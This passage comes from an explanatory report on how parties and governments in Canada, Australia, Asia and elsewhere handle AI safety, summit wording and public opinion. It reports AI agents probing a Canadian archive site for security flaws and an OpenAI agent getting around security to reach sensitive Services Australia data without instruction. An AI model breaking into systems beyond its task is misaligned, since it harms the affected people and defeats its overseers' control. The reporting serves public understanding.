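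Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a left-leaning party that wants Quebec to become independent. No British party has collectively backed a ban. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, so it probably accounts for most of the campaign's total. Its MPs may have heard more about the risk than others, because Bengio works in Montreal and ControlAI's Canadian campaign is led from the same research community. The Bloc also runs candidates only in Quebec, so it will never have to carry out the policy as a national government, which makes the policy easier to support.

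The list contains no New Democrats or Greens, but this means little because the two parties won only eight seats between them. ControlAI has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators, and most of them have evidently not signed.

The House of Commons ethics committee, which a Conservative chairs, began studying AI and its regulation in September 2025. Campaigners told the committee that Canada should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence there, and Solomon appeared before it in February 2026. By April, competing priorities and "parliamentary gamesmanship" were delaying the study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026).

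### The attacks on Canadian systems

In late September 2026 the research firm Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada. Of the 899 requests Transluce captured for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, most were ordinary searches, but 13 probed the site for security flaws. Riehl (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, reports that the attempt failed and that Transluce did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in other incidents.

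The agents were apparently looking for publicly available information. This worries safety researchers because an agent with a harmless task seems to have tried hacking to finish it. Canada's digital security agency said that public websites routinely receive such requests and that it had no indication of a breach.

A second case, in December, did far more damage but had a more familiar cause. Intruders got into the foreign ministry's export control system, affecting about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents. The government thought the intruders were malicious people using AI-assisted tools, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026). Carney said cyber threats had "changed quite dramatically over the last six months" and that Canada could use offensive cyber capabilities if appropriate.

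Ministers treated both cases as problems of cyber defence, and there is little sign that opposition parties turned either into a dispute about frontier AI. Blaming the government for losing 125,000 documents was easier, because it required no view on how companies should train models.

A fatal shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, did more to put AI safety on Parliament's agenda. On 29 September, after reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that fall. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that it was not clear whether he meant a new law or the digital safety bill that the Liberals had already proposed. The demand for rules after the shooting concerned the present harm of how a chatbot treats a dangerous user, rather than loss of control.

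### Australia

Australia's Labor government came closer than Canada's to binding rules for frontier models. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to test the systems, keep records, let people intervene, and give users a way to challenge decisions. He also proposed applying the guardrails to all advanced general-purpose models, because nobody could predict every use for them.

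Labor won a much bigger majority in May 2025 and then dropped the proposed guardrails. Husic lost his ministry in a deal between the party's factions. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws were enough. In December 2025 Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and focused on investment, skills and adoption. Shortly before, the government had announced an AI Safety Institute with about A$30 million to test models and advise regulators. Like its British counterpart, it can't force companies to hand over models.

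Neither the opposition nor the Senate forced Labor to retreat, since Labor and the Greens together have a narrow Senate majority and could have passed the guardrails without conservative votes. Husic still argues for an AI law from the backbenches, the Greens also want binding rules, and independents such as Senator David Pocock have criticised the lack of them. Much of this pressure concerns present harms. For example, Pocock has proposed a law against deepfakes, and the independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a ban on AI tools that make images of child abuse.

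Andrew Leigh, a junior minister in Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government, published a book about existential risk in 2021, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, with a chapter on superintelligence. The government considered rules for advanced models but abandoned them. Having a minister who takes the risk seriously evidently isn't enough if AI isn't his responsibility and the prime minister's priority is growth.

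### The attack on Services Australia

On 24 September 2026, Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website some months earlier (ABC News, *'Extreme concern'*, 2026). The affected agency was Services Australia, which handles health insurance and welfare payments. Ghoshal's *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (2026) reports that the model got around security and reached sensitive health and crime data without direct instruction, and calls this arguably the first time an AI system had broken into a government network.

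Albanese called the attack "obviously unacceptable". 2GB's *‘Extremely concerning’* (2026) reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, found it "extremely concerning". There is less evidence of how the conservative opposition responded. The Greens and the independents had already been asking for binding rules, so the attack helped their case.

The government then had the prime minister's department (PM&C) investigate. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had been constructive after it first told Services Australia, but that the timing and method of that disclosure were inadequate. The government's own procedures had also failed. Agencies had designed them for malicious attackers, and officials did not consider the wider policy questions early on because nobody was sure whether an errant AI agent was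 something new.

The officials warned that the behaviour of advanced AI would probably remain "difficult to predict, monitor and control". They wanted regulation to give companies incentives for safety as strong as the market's incentives for speed, with "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct. Their position is much closer to Husic's than to the December 2025 plan.

Their recommendations are milder. They say the government should "consider" making companies report misaligned behaviour and agent attacks within a fixed time. They also want it to arrange staff exchanges with frontier companies and keep encouraging those companies to set up research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage".

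That last idea shows how dependence works even after an attack. A company with laboratories in Sydney has staff and property that an Australian court can reach, so the government would gain some leverage, but it would also have jobs and investment to lose in a dispute with the company. The attack made Australian officials both more willing to regulate the companies and more eager to have them nearby.

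### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The parties agreed on the act in the middle of a constitutional crisis. The Assembly had impeached the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, twelve days earlier for declaring martial law, and it impeached the acting president the day after the vote.

They could agree partly because the Act offers something to everyone. Legislators merged 19 bills into it. It supports research, data centres and small firms, requires labels on AI-generated content, and sets duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Under the government's detailed rules, this duty applies only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's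 threshold, so it is likely to cover very few models.

The maximum fine of about $20,000 is trivial for any company that can afford such training, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Because the Act's duties are weak, the near-unanimous vote for it is not good evidence that the parties would agree on stronger ones. Legislators could also vote for the Act without believing in existential risk, and no major party has championed that issue.

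South Korean parties compete over who will invest more in AI. In the 2025 presidential election, the Democratic candidate, Lee Jae-myung, and his conservative rival, Kim Moon-soo, each promised about 100 trillion won, around $70 billion. Lee won and set out to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. He chose his science minister from LG's AI laboratory and his AI adviser from Naver, the country's largest search company. His government also funded a competition among Korean firms to build a national model. Because it has AI developers like LG, Naver and SK Telecom, South Korea is less dependent on American models than Canada or Australia, though its data centres still rely on American chips.

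### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in May 2025. It created a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and directs companies to cooperate with the government. Ministers can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights, and can advise the company responsible, but the Act contains no fines. The government aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

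Japan's Liberal Democratic Party and its partner had lost their lower house majority the previous October, so they relied on opposition votes to pass the bill. The main disagreement was over how well it protected people from present harms. Japan has also had an AI safety institute since February 2024 and led the G7's work on a voluntary code for advanced AI, but officials did most of this without dispute between the parties. Sanae Takaichi, a more nationalist leader from the same party, became prime minister in October 2025 and has treated AI mainly as a strategic industry.

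One new Japanese party, Team Mirai, does campaign on technology. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded it in 2025, and it won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. He wants the state to use AI to consult citizens and run services better. Anno found support among Japanese voters for promoting the use of AI, whereas an engineer with a new party in another country might have campaigned on the dangers of superintelligence.

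### India

India's government, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, mainly emphasizes development and inclusion. Narendra Modi's ministers talk about AI that works in India's many languages, advises farmers and provides cheap health care. The government's IndiaAI Mission, which began in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, pays for computing power that start-ups and universities can rent cheaply, and supports Indian language models.

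That same month, the technology ministry told platforms to get official permission before releasing unreliable models, after Google's chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Modi. Investors and start-ups protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement within two weeks. The guidelines it published in November 2025 recommend no new AI law for now and include the principle "innovation over restraint". They mention loss of control only in a list of risks.

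The opposition mostly attacks the government for doing too little to build Indian technology. Rahul Gandhi, who leads the Congress party in the lower house, has argued that AI is worthless without data and that India is letting foreigners control its data. A politician from the governing BJP could make the same argument about dependence. One BJP backbencher has proposed an AI bill with an ethics committee and fines for biased systems, though Indian backbenchers' bills hardly ever pass.

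No prominent politician in either party has championed the issue of existential risk, which competes for attention with more visible needs. A politician whose voters lack doctors can more easily defend a medical chatbot than a pause on research done in San Francisco.

### China

Nobody in China can win office by promising stricter AI rules, so ministries, scientists, companies and party leaders argue about them mostly in private.

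Outsiders can sometimes detect these arguments by comparing drafts. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet, proposed requiring everything a public chatbot produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Seven agencies, including those responsible for industry, science and economic planning, issued the final rules in July. Developers now only had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and research on systems the public can't use was exempt. Ministries with an interest in growth had probably pushed back, perhaps on behalf of companies.

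A comprehensive AI law had a similar fate. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and legal scholars published competing drafts. The 2025 plan omitted it, but nobody announced a decision to abandon the law or explained who had objected.

The risk of losing control of AI entered China's official documents in several ways, but scientists raised it first. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, who has led an official expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a 2024 paper on extreme risks with Bengio and others. Both have more standing with China's leaders than most Western campaigners have with theirs. China had also signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

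In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on disasters and other threats to public security. That September, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published a framework on AI risks, including the risk that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In February 2025 the government added AI incidents to its national emergency plan. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks and that China needed early warning and emergency response systems.

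These documents are fairly good evidence that Chinese officials and scientists are now free to treat loss of control as a legitimate subject, and can cite the party's own words when they ask for money to study it. Xi's personal involvement makes it unlikely that a junior committee included the language by mistake.

The documents can't show how many leaders are worried, or what they would give up to reduce the danger. Some of the language may be meant for foreign audiences, since warnings about uncontrolled AI help China present itself as a responsible power, as in its account of Xi's talks with Trump in November 2026. In August 2025 the State Council told the whole economy to adopt AI quickly, setting a target of more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027. A government can sincerely want both safety and speed, so its preference would become clear only if the two conflicted.

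China's binding rules are better evidence than speeches, and they mostly concern dangers other than loss of control. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a developer must check it against 31 risks in an official standard. These include forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy violations, but not loss of control. The framework that does discuss loss of control is only guidance, and the safety commitments that seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 are also voluntary.

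The lack of open opposition to China's AI policy is not evidence that its ministries, companies and scientists agree with it. A Chinese official who disagrees with Xi about AI would be unwise to say so in public, and a scientist who wanted a complete halt to frontier development would also have to be careful. In the United States, a politician who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is nonsense usually says so, as Trump has.

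## Safety, security or human control: the words governments choose

A government can influence which politicians take an interest in AI by choosing what to call the problem. Political scientists call this framing, which means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. Framing works partly by affecting which institutions take charge of an issue. If a prime minister calls AI a security problem, the interior and defence ministries have a strong claim to handle it. They will consult the intelligence agencies and allied governments they already work with, and parties that usually back those agencies have a reason to back the policy. Equality bodies and human rights lawyers have the better claim if the prime minister calls AI a matter of ethics. The American state legislators did something similar when they presented AI bills as matters of insurance or hiring.

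Six words are common. A determined minister could fit almost any risk under any of them, but each makes some risks easy to overlook.

| Word | Who it attracts | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technical researchers, product regulators, campaigners on existential risk | Who owns AI and who profits from it |
| Security | Defence and interior ministries, intelligence agencies, conservatives | Discrimination, and accidents with no enemy behind them |
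| Ethics | Human rights lawyers, universities, greens and the left | Loss of control |
| Sovereignty | Industry ministries, domestic AI companies, nationalists, critics of American power | Dangers from a country's own models |
| Innovation | Finance ministries, investors, most governing parties | Most risks except falling behind |
| Human control | Safety campaigners, trade unions, religious groups, some military officials | Harm that the people in charge of AI do on purpose |

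"Safety" has become the hardest of these words to use in Washington. Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that in April 2025 Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. His complaint had some basis, because people had used "AI safety" for work on misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as on catastrophes. A Republican who disliked the other work could easily come to distrust the work on catastrophes too.

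The Trump administration acted on this distrust. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, told scientists who worked with it that it had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In June the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

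### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Sunak called his 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. None of the next three summits in the series had "safety" in its title.

| Summit | What the final text contains on loss of control | Who signed, out of the US, UK and China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A warning about "unintended issues of control" | All three |
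| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | A passage on AI that evades human oversight, deceives people or copies itself | US and UK |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | China |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | All three |

The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers fairness, bias and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. It also asks countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so a government could sign for any of these reasons.

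In Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the EU put safety beside innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". This seemed to give safety less priority, but the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the most detailed passage about loss of control in the series of summits. They recognised that a model might get around its safeguards, manipulate people, or replicate itself without human permission, according to the Australian Government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China did not sign the leaders' text or the ministers' text.

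The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praise the two earlier summits and promise more work on risks to the integrity of information. China and India were among the 58 countries that signed.

The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi text, as reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). One of its seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI", but there the countries mostly endorsed industry's voluntary measures and a shared collection of technical tools. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind the declaration,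 and the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later put the total at 91. During the same summit at which it endorsed open cooperation with China, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The hosts had a lot of influence over these titles and texts. Emmanuel Macron wanted investment in French AI, and Narendra Modi's government wanted AI for development, so the change of language doesn't prove that other governments had stopped believing in catastrophic risk. It does suggest how little on the subject they could all agree to sign. China accepted a brief mention of control at Bletchley but did not sign the detailed version in Seoul, and all three powers came together again only around a text that left control out. (China may have had other reasons for not signing in Seoul.)

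### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this objection almost word for word in a letter to another peer five months later. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

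The American government gave no official reason. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity was part of it. JD Vance's speech at the summit suggests that he also disliked anything that might lead to regulation. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" but used the language of security when he spoke about rival states. DW reports his warning that buying cheap technology from authoritarian governments would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

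Britain's explanation fits the Paris text, which has nothing on national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, and the explanation became less convincing a year later, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration. In that declaration the countries merely noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important", and they were no clearer about global governance than in the Paris text. One obvious difference is that the United States signed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris one.

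This is consistent with the suspicion that Starmer's government didn't want to take a different position from Washington, though two summits are limited evidence. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* argues for considering domestic causes too. Starmer had adopted his AI growth plan only a month before the Paris summit, so he may have found little to like in the statement whatever Trump did.

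### Prosperity in the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, changed their language in a similar way. Kraus compared statements by the leaders and their ministers from 2016 onwards. The early ones were mostly about AI's benefits but also addressed its risks. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct asking developers to test models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. In 2024 its leaders invited Pope Francis to speak, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

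In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". The main dangers in it are pressure on power grids and "exclusion from today's technological revolution". People who worry about exclusion want more AI, as did the politicians in Chueri and Törnberg's study who warned about falling behind.

Counting one word in one document is a crude test, and leaders writing about prosperity will naturally concentrate on it, but they chose the topic. Starmer and Canada's Mark Carney, who hosted the meeting, supported the statement from the left, and Trump and Giorgia Meloni supported it from the right.

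Kraus gives Trump much of the responsibility. The 2023 code drew heavily on promises that AI companies had made to Biden's White House, so it lost its main sponsor when Biden left. Other leaders may also have avoided a subject that would annoy Trump while he was threatening them with tariffs. But Trump's influence can't explain why France resisted strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, only 18 months after proposing that the AI Act cover them. Kraus thinks a wider fear of missing out on AI's profits also mattered, and ministers of any party can share that fear.

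### The return of human control

In the autumn of 2026, leaders started talking about control again. When Xi Jinping visited the White House that September, he said that AI should be "always under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In November, Burnham centred his proposed G20 agreement on the idea that people "must always retain control over AI systems".

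"Human control" has at least three meanings. In the technical sense, people can notice when a system goes wrong and stop it. In the military sense, a person approves an attack. In the political sense, governments rather than companies decide how AI develops. Burnham's principles are mainly about the technical sense, but he also said in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Xi can't have meant elected governments. A democracy and a one-party state can both endorse the phrase because it doesn't specify which humans are in control. For the same reason, it doesn't protect people whose own government uses AI to spy on them.

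The United States and China have agreed to much less than the headlines suggest, and the evidence for what they agreed varies in quality. The firmest commitment came after Xi's September visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. This commitment is modest, and neither government has promised to restrict its own AI. But both announced the channel publicly, so each can complain if the other doesn't answer.

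The phrase "always under human control" is weaker evidence of an agreement because it comes from China's account of what Xi said. Trump was resisting restrictions on AI at the time, but *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries had just held a dialogue on the subject.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted that he gave no details. Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They were still far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed that same day. Trump's two positions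 don't strictly contradict each other, since he could accept a private understanding with Xi and still oppose rules that apply to everyone.

The most specific claim about the Shenzhen talks comes from one American official, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

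Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and it would have built on Biden and Xi's earlier agreement to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. But without a text, outsiders can't tell what counts as a "major" action, or whether a commander who approves a thousand targets in a minute is "involved".

Bessent called AI "SI", short for superintelligence. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump's officials now use the term for advanced AI in general. Most researchers use it much more narrowly, so a voter who learned the word from Trump might think Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence would shut down the whole AI industry.

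### What security language gains and loses

Some supporters of AI safety think they should talk about security instead, because conservatives already care about it. Some evidence from the United States supports this view. The renamed American centre still tests frontier models, and the White House told it in the 2025 AI Action Plan to look for national security risks in them. The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, whose name now includes "measurement, evaluation and science" instead of "safety". The German Marshall Fund therefore advises Europeans who want to work with Americans to talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children or privacy.

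Narrower words seem to help win support from both parties in the American states. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on transparency. Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. But introducing a bill is easy, and the three states with frontier AI laws in force or newly passed are all Democratic.

At the federal level, changing the name helped preserve testing and research, which most Republicans never opposed very strongly. It did not produce binding rules, because Trump objects to restricting American companies, whatever the rules are called. Leicht adds that legislators will notice if the "head of AI security" makes the same arguments as the old head of AI safety. He thinks "security sounds great to Republicans" can't be the answer when they ask what the difference is.

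A more serious objection is that security language narrows the issue to hostile states and criminals. In May 2026 Bessent said that future American talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). Such an agreement could make it harder for a terrorist to get help with a biological weapon, but it would do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. The American order in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models had the same limitation, since it treated the danger as a matter of who was using them.

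Security officials may also want more AI sooner. In 2025 NATO published the summary of a plan for its members to put new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. It described some risks as "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption", in a passage that Kraus quotes. Officials who prepare for war have good reason to fear that an enemy will get better AI first. Safety campaigners who recruit them gain powerful allies, but some of those allies will want to speed up the race that worries the campaigners.

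Britain's experience is more encouraging, because its renamed institute still works on loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the institute told Burnham in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The renaming mainly led it to drop its work on bias, which it had promised in 2023 to study.

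Staffing probably made the difference, because Britain had already hired researchers who worried about loss of control when it changed the name. A government that first assigns AI to an interior ministry without such researchers is more likely to interpret security narrowly, and changing the word later may not help much.

One reader who replied to Leicht wanted to keep the word "security" but widen its meaning, so that AI would count as "a potential adversary in its own right" and not just as a tool that enemies use. Most defence ministries would have found this far-fetched in 2025. It became easier to argue after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Services Australia with no hostile government or criminal directing them. But Australia's procedures failed, which suggests that security officials don't yet treat AI as a potential adversary.

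## Whether voters divide as their parties do

American voters disagree about AI much less than their politicians do. Most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, although Democrats are more likely to think companies are moving too fast. In Britain and Germany, people on the economic left and right mostly agree that AI needs rules.

### What Americans fear and want

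Most Americans say that AI could threaten humanity when a pollster raises the possibility. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults nationwide were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll the same month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

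These questions are easy to agree with, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still see a "real possibility" of it. When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, before the alarm of September 2026. It found that 56% worried only a little or not at all about AI's possible effects, though worry had grown since 2023 (Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*).

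More people support rules on AI than fear that it will cause extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the idea. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted new regulations and that Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)).

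More than half of voters also opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). That result is harder to interpret because Trump's officials had by then started calling all advanced AI "super intelligence".

### Republican voters and Republican leaders

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published the most useful poll for comparing the parties' supporters on 8 October 2026. It asked American adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

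That is a large gap, but it still means half of Republicans disagree with a president who opposes slowing down. The parties' voters are closer on keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this.

Quinnipiac's result on safety standards also suggests that Republican voters don't share their leaders' resistance to rules. Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves Republicans, so even if all of the 9% who opposed the standards were Republicans, they would be a minority of the party's supporters.

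Republican voters are closer to Trump on China. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with China and to grow the economy. Americans were split in the Politico poll on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Republican leaders may therefore represent their voters better than the figures on extinction suggest.

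They may also be able to satisfy many of these voters without a strict law. People who want the government to keep AI under control may still accept voluntary testing, and they may disagree about whether a federal law should override California's. Still, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so Democrats had not clearly won voters' trust on it.

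### How the American gap has moved

*How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier American studies, conservatives tended to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI. Four months later, a study described in *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.) found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern. The gap of about 25 points in the AP-NORC poll therefore looks new.

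If so, the gap opened after the politicians had divided, which would be consistent with voters taking cues from their leaders. But the pollsters asked different questions. The wording "too fast" prompts people to take a side on a slowdown, which Trump had publicly rejected a few weeks earlier, whereas "concerned" does not. Voters' fears may therefore have changed less than the polls suggest.

Gallup has asked the same questions each year with Bentley University, so its figures are better for measuring change. In 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. That share fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Opinion is now close to its 2023 level, when the parties' politicians were still working together. In addition, 79% now expect AI to reduce employment over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025.

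The only clear party trend in Gallup's polling is a fall in Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, from 41% to 35% in a year. This was the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans are still the most likely to trust businesses to do so. On this measure, Republican voters have moved away from the Tech Right while their party's leaders were defending it.

### Left, right and authority in Britain

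Sippy and colleagues grouped Britons by their values rather than their votes in a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, published in July 2025. They used a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran with public research funding. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian, with about 1,080 people in each group. "Libertarian" here means socially liberal, because the scale measures attitudes to things like tradition and criminal sentences. A person at that end of the scale may well want a large state.

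| Share who agreed | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| A government regulator's approval would make them more comfortable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |
| Worried that care robots would cost jobs | 62% | 44% | 52% | 54% |
| Worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations | 63% | 45% | 61% | 47% |
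| Worried that AI would discriminate when deciding who gets welfare | 23% | 8% | 18% | 11% |

Left-wing and right-wing voters differ a lot over AI's present harms but very little over regulation. Their split in how much they worry about jobs resembles the one Chueri and Törnberg found between left-wing and right-wing parties in parliamentary speeches, but their views on regulation don't follow that pattern.

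Most of the small differences over rules remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills. But income and digital skills mattered more than politics. In their model, having basic digital skills raised the odds of choosing laws by about 70%, while a one-point move to the right on the left–right scale lowered them by about 11%.

Across the whole public, 72% chose laws, up from 62% in 2023. Choosing laws isn't quite the same as supporting a bill, because the researchers asked what would make people "more comfortable with AI technologies being used" and let them tick as many of eight options as they liked. Respondents were also thinking about uses such as cancer scans, driverless cars and chatbots, so the chapter is evidence about attitudes to ordinary AI rules, not about extinction or frontier models.

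Some British evidence is broken down by party, but it mostly concerns questions other than AI safety. A June 2026 poll by City AM and Freshwater Strategy found that Labour supporters were more likely than other major parties' voters to use tools like ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Among all voters, 31% expected AI's effect on Britain over the next three years to be positive and 28% expected it to be negative, but 67% thought AI would replace jobs faster than it created them.

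Labour may have so many AI users partly because the people most worried about AI have been leaving the party. The research groups Diffusion and CPS Insights had YouGov survey 2,911 British adults in December 2025, with extra interviews among ethnic minorities and in marginal seats. Their report, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, says that people who voted Labour in 2024 but would no longer do so were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Those former Labour voters were moving in large numbers to both the Greens and Reform UK.

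Diffusion overstates its case when it concludes that anxiety about AI is reshaping the electoral map. People who are unhappy with a government are often anxious about many things, and a single survey can't separate the effect of AI from that of the cost of living. The survey does show that a Labour minister who listens only to loyal supporters will hear an unusually optimistic view of AI.

### Green and Reform voters on billionaires

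Diffusion also asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Among Green voters, 90% chose the first, as did 62% of Labour voters, 55% of Reform voters and 47% of Conservatives. Diffusion recommends that campaigners describe AI regulation as reining in the power of technology billionaires, because this would appeal to both Green and Reform supporters.

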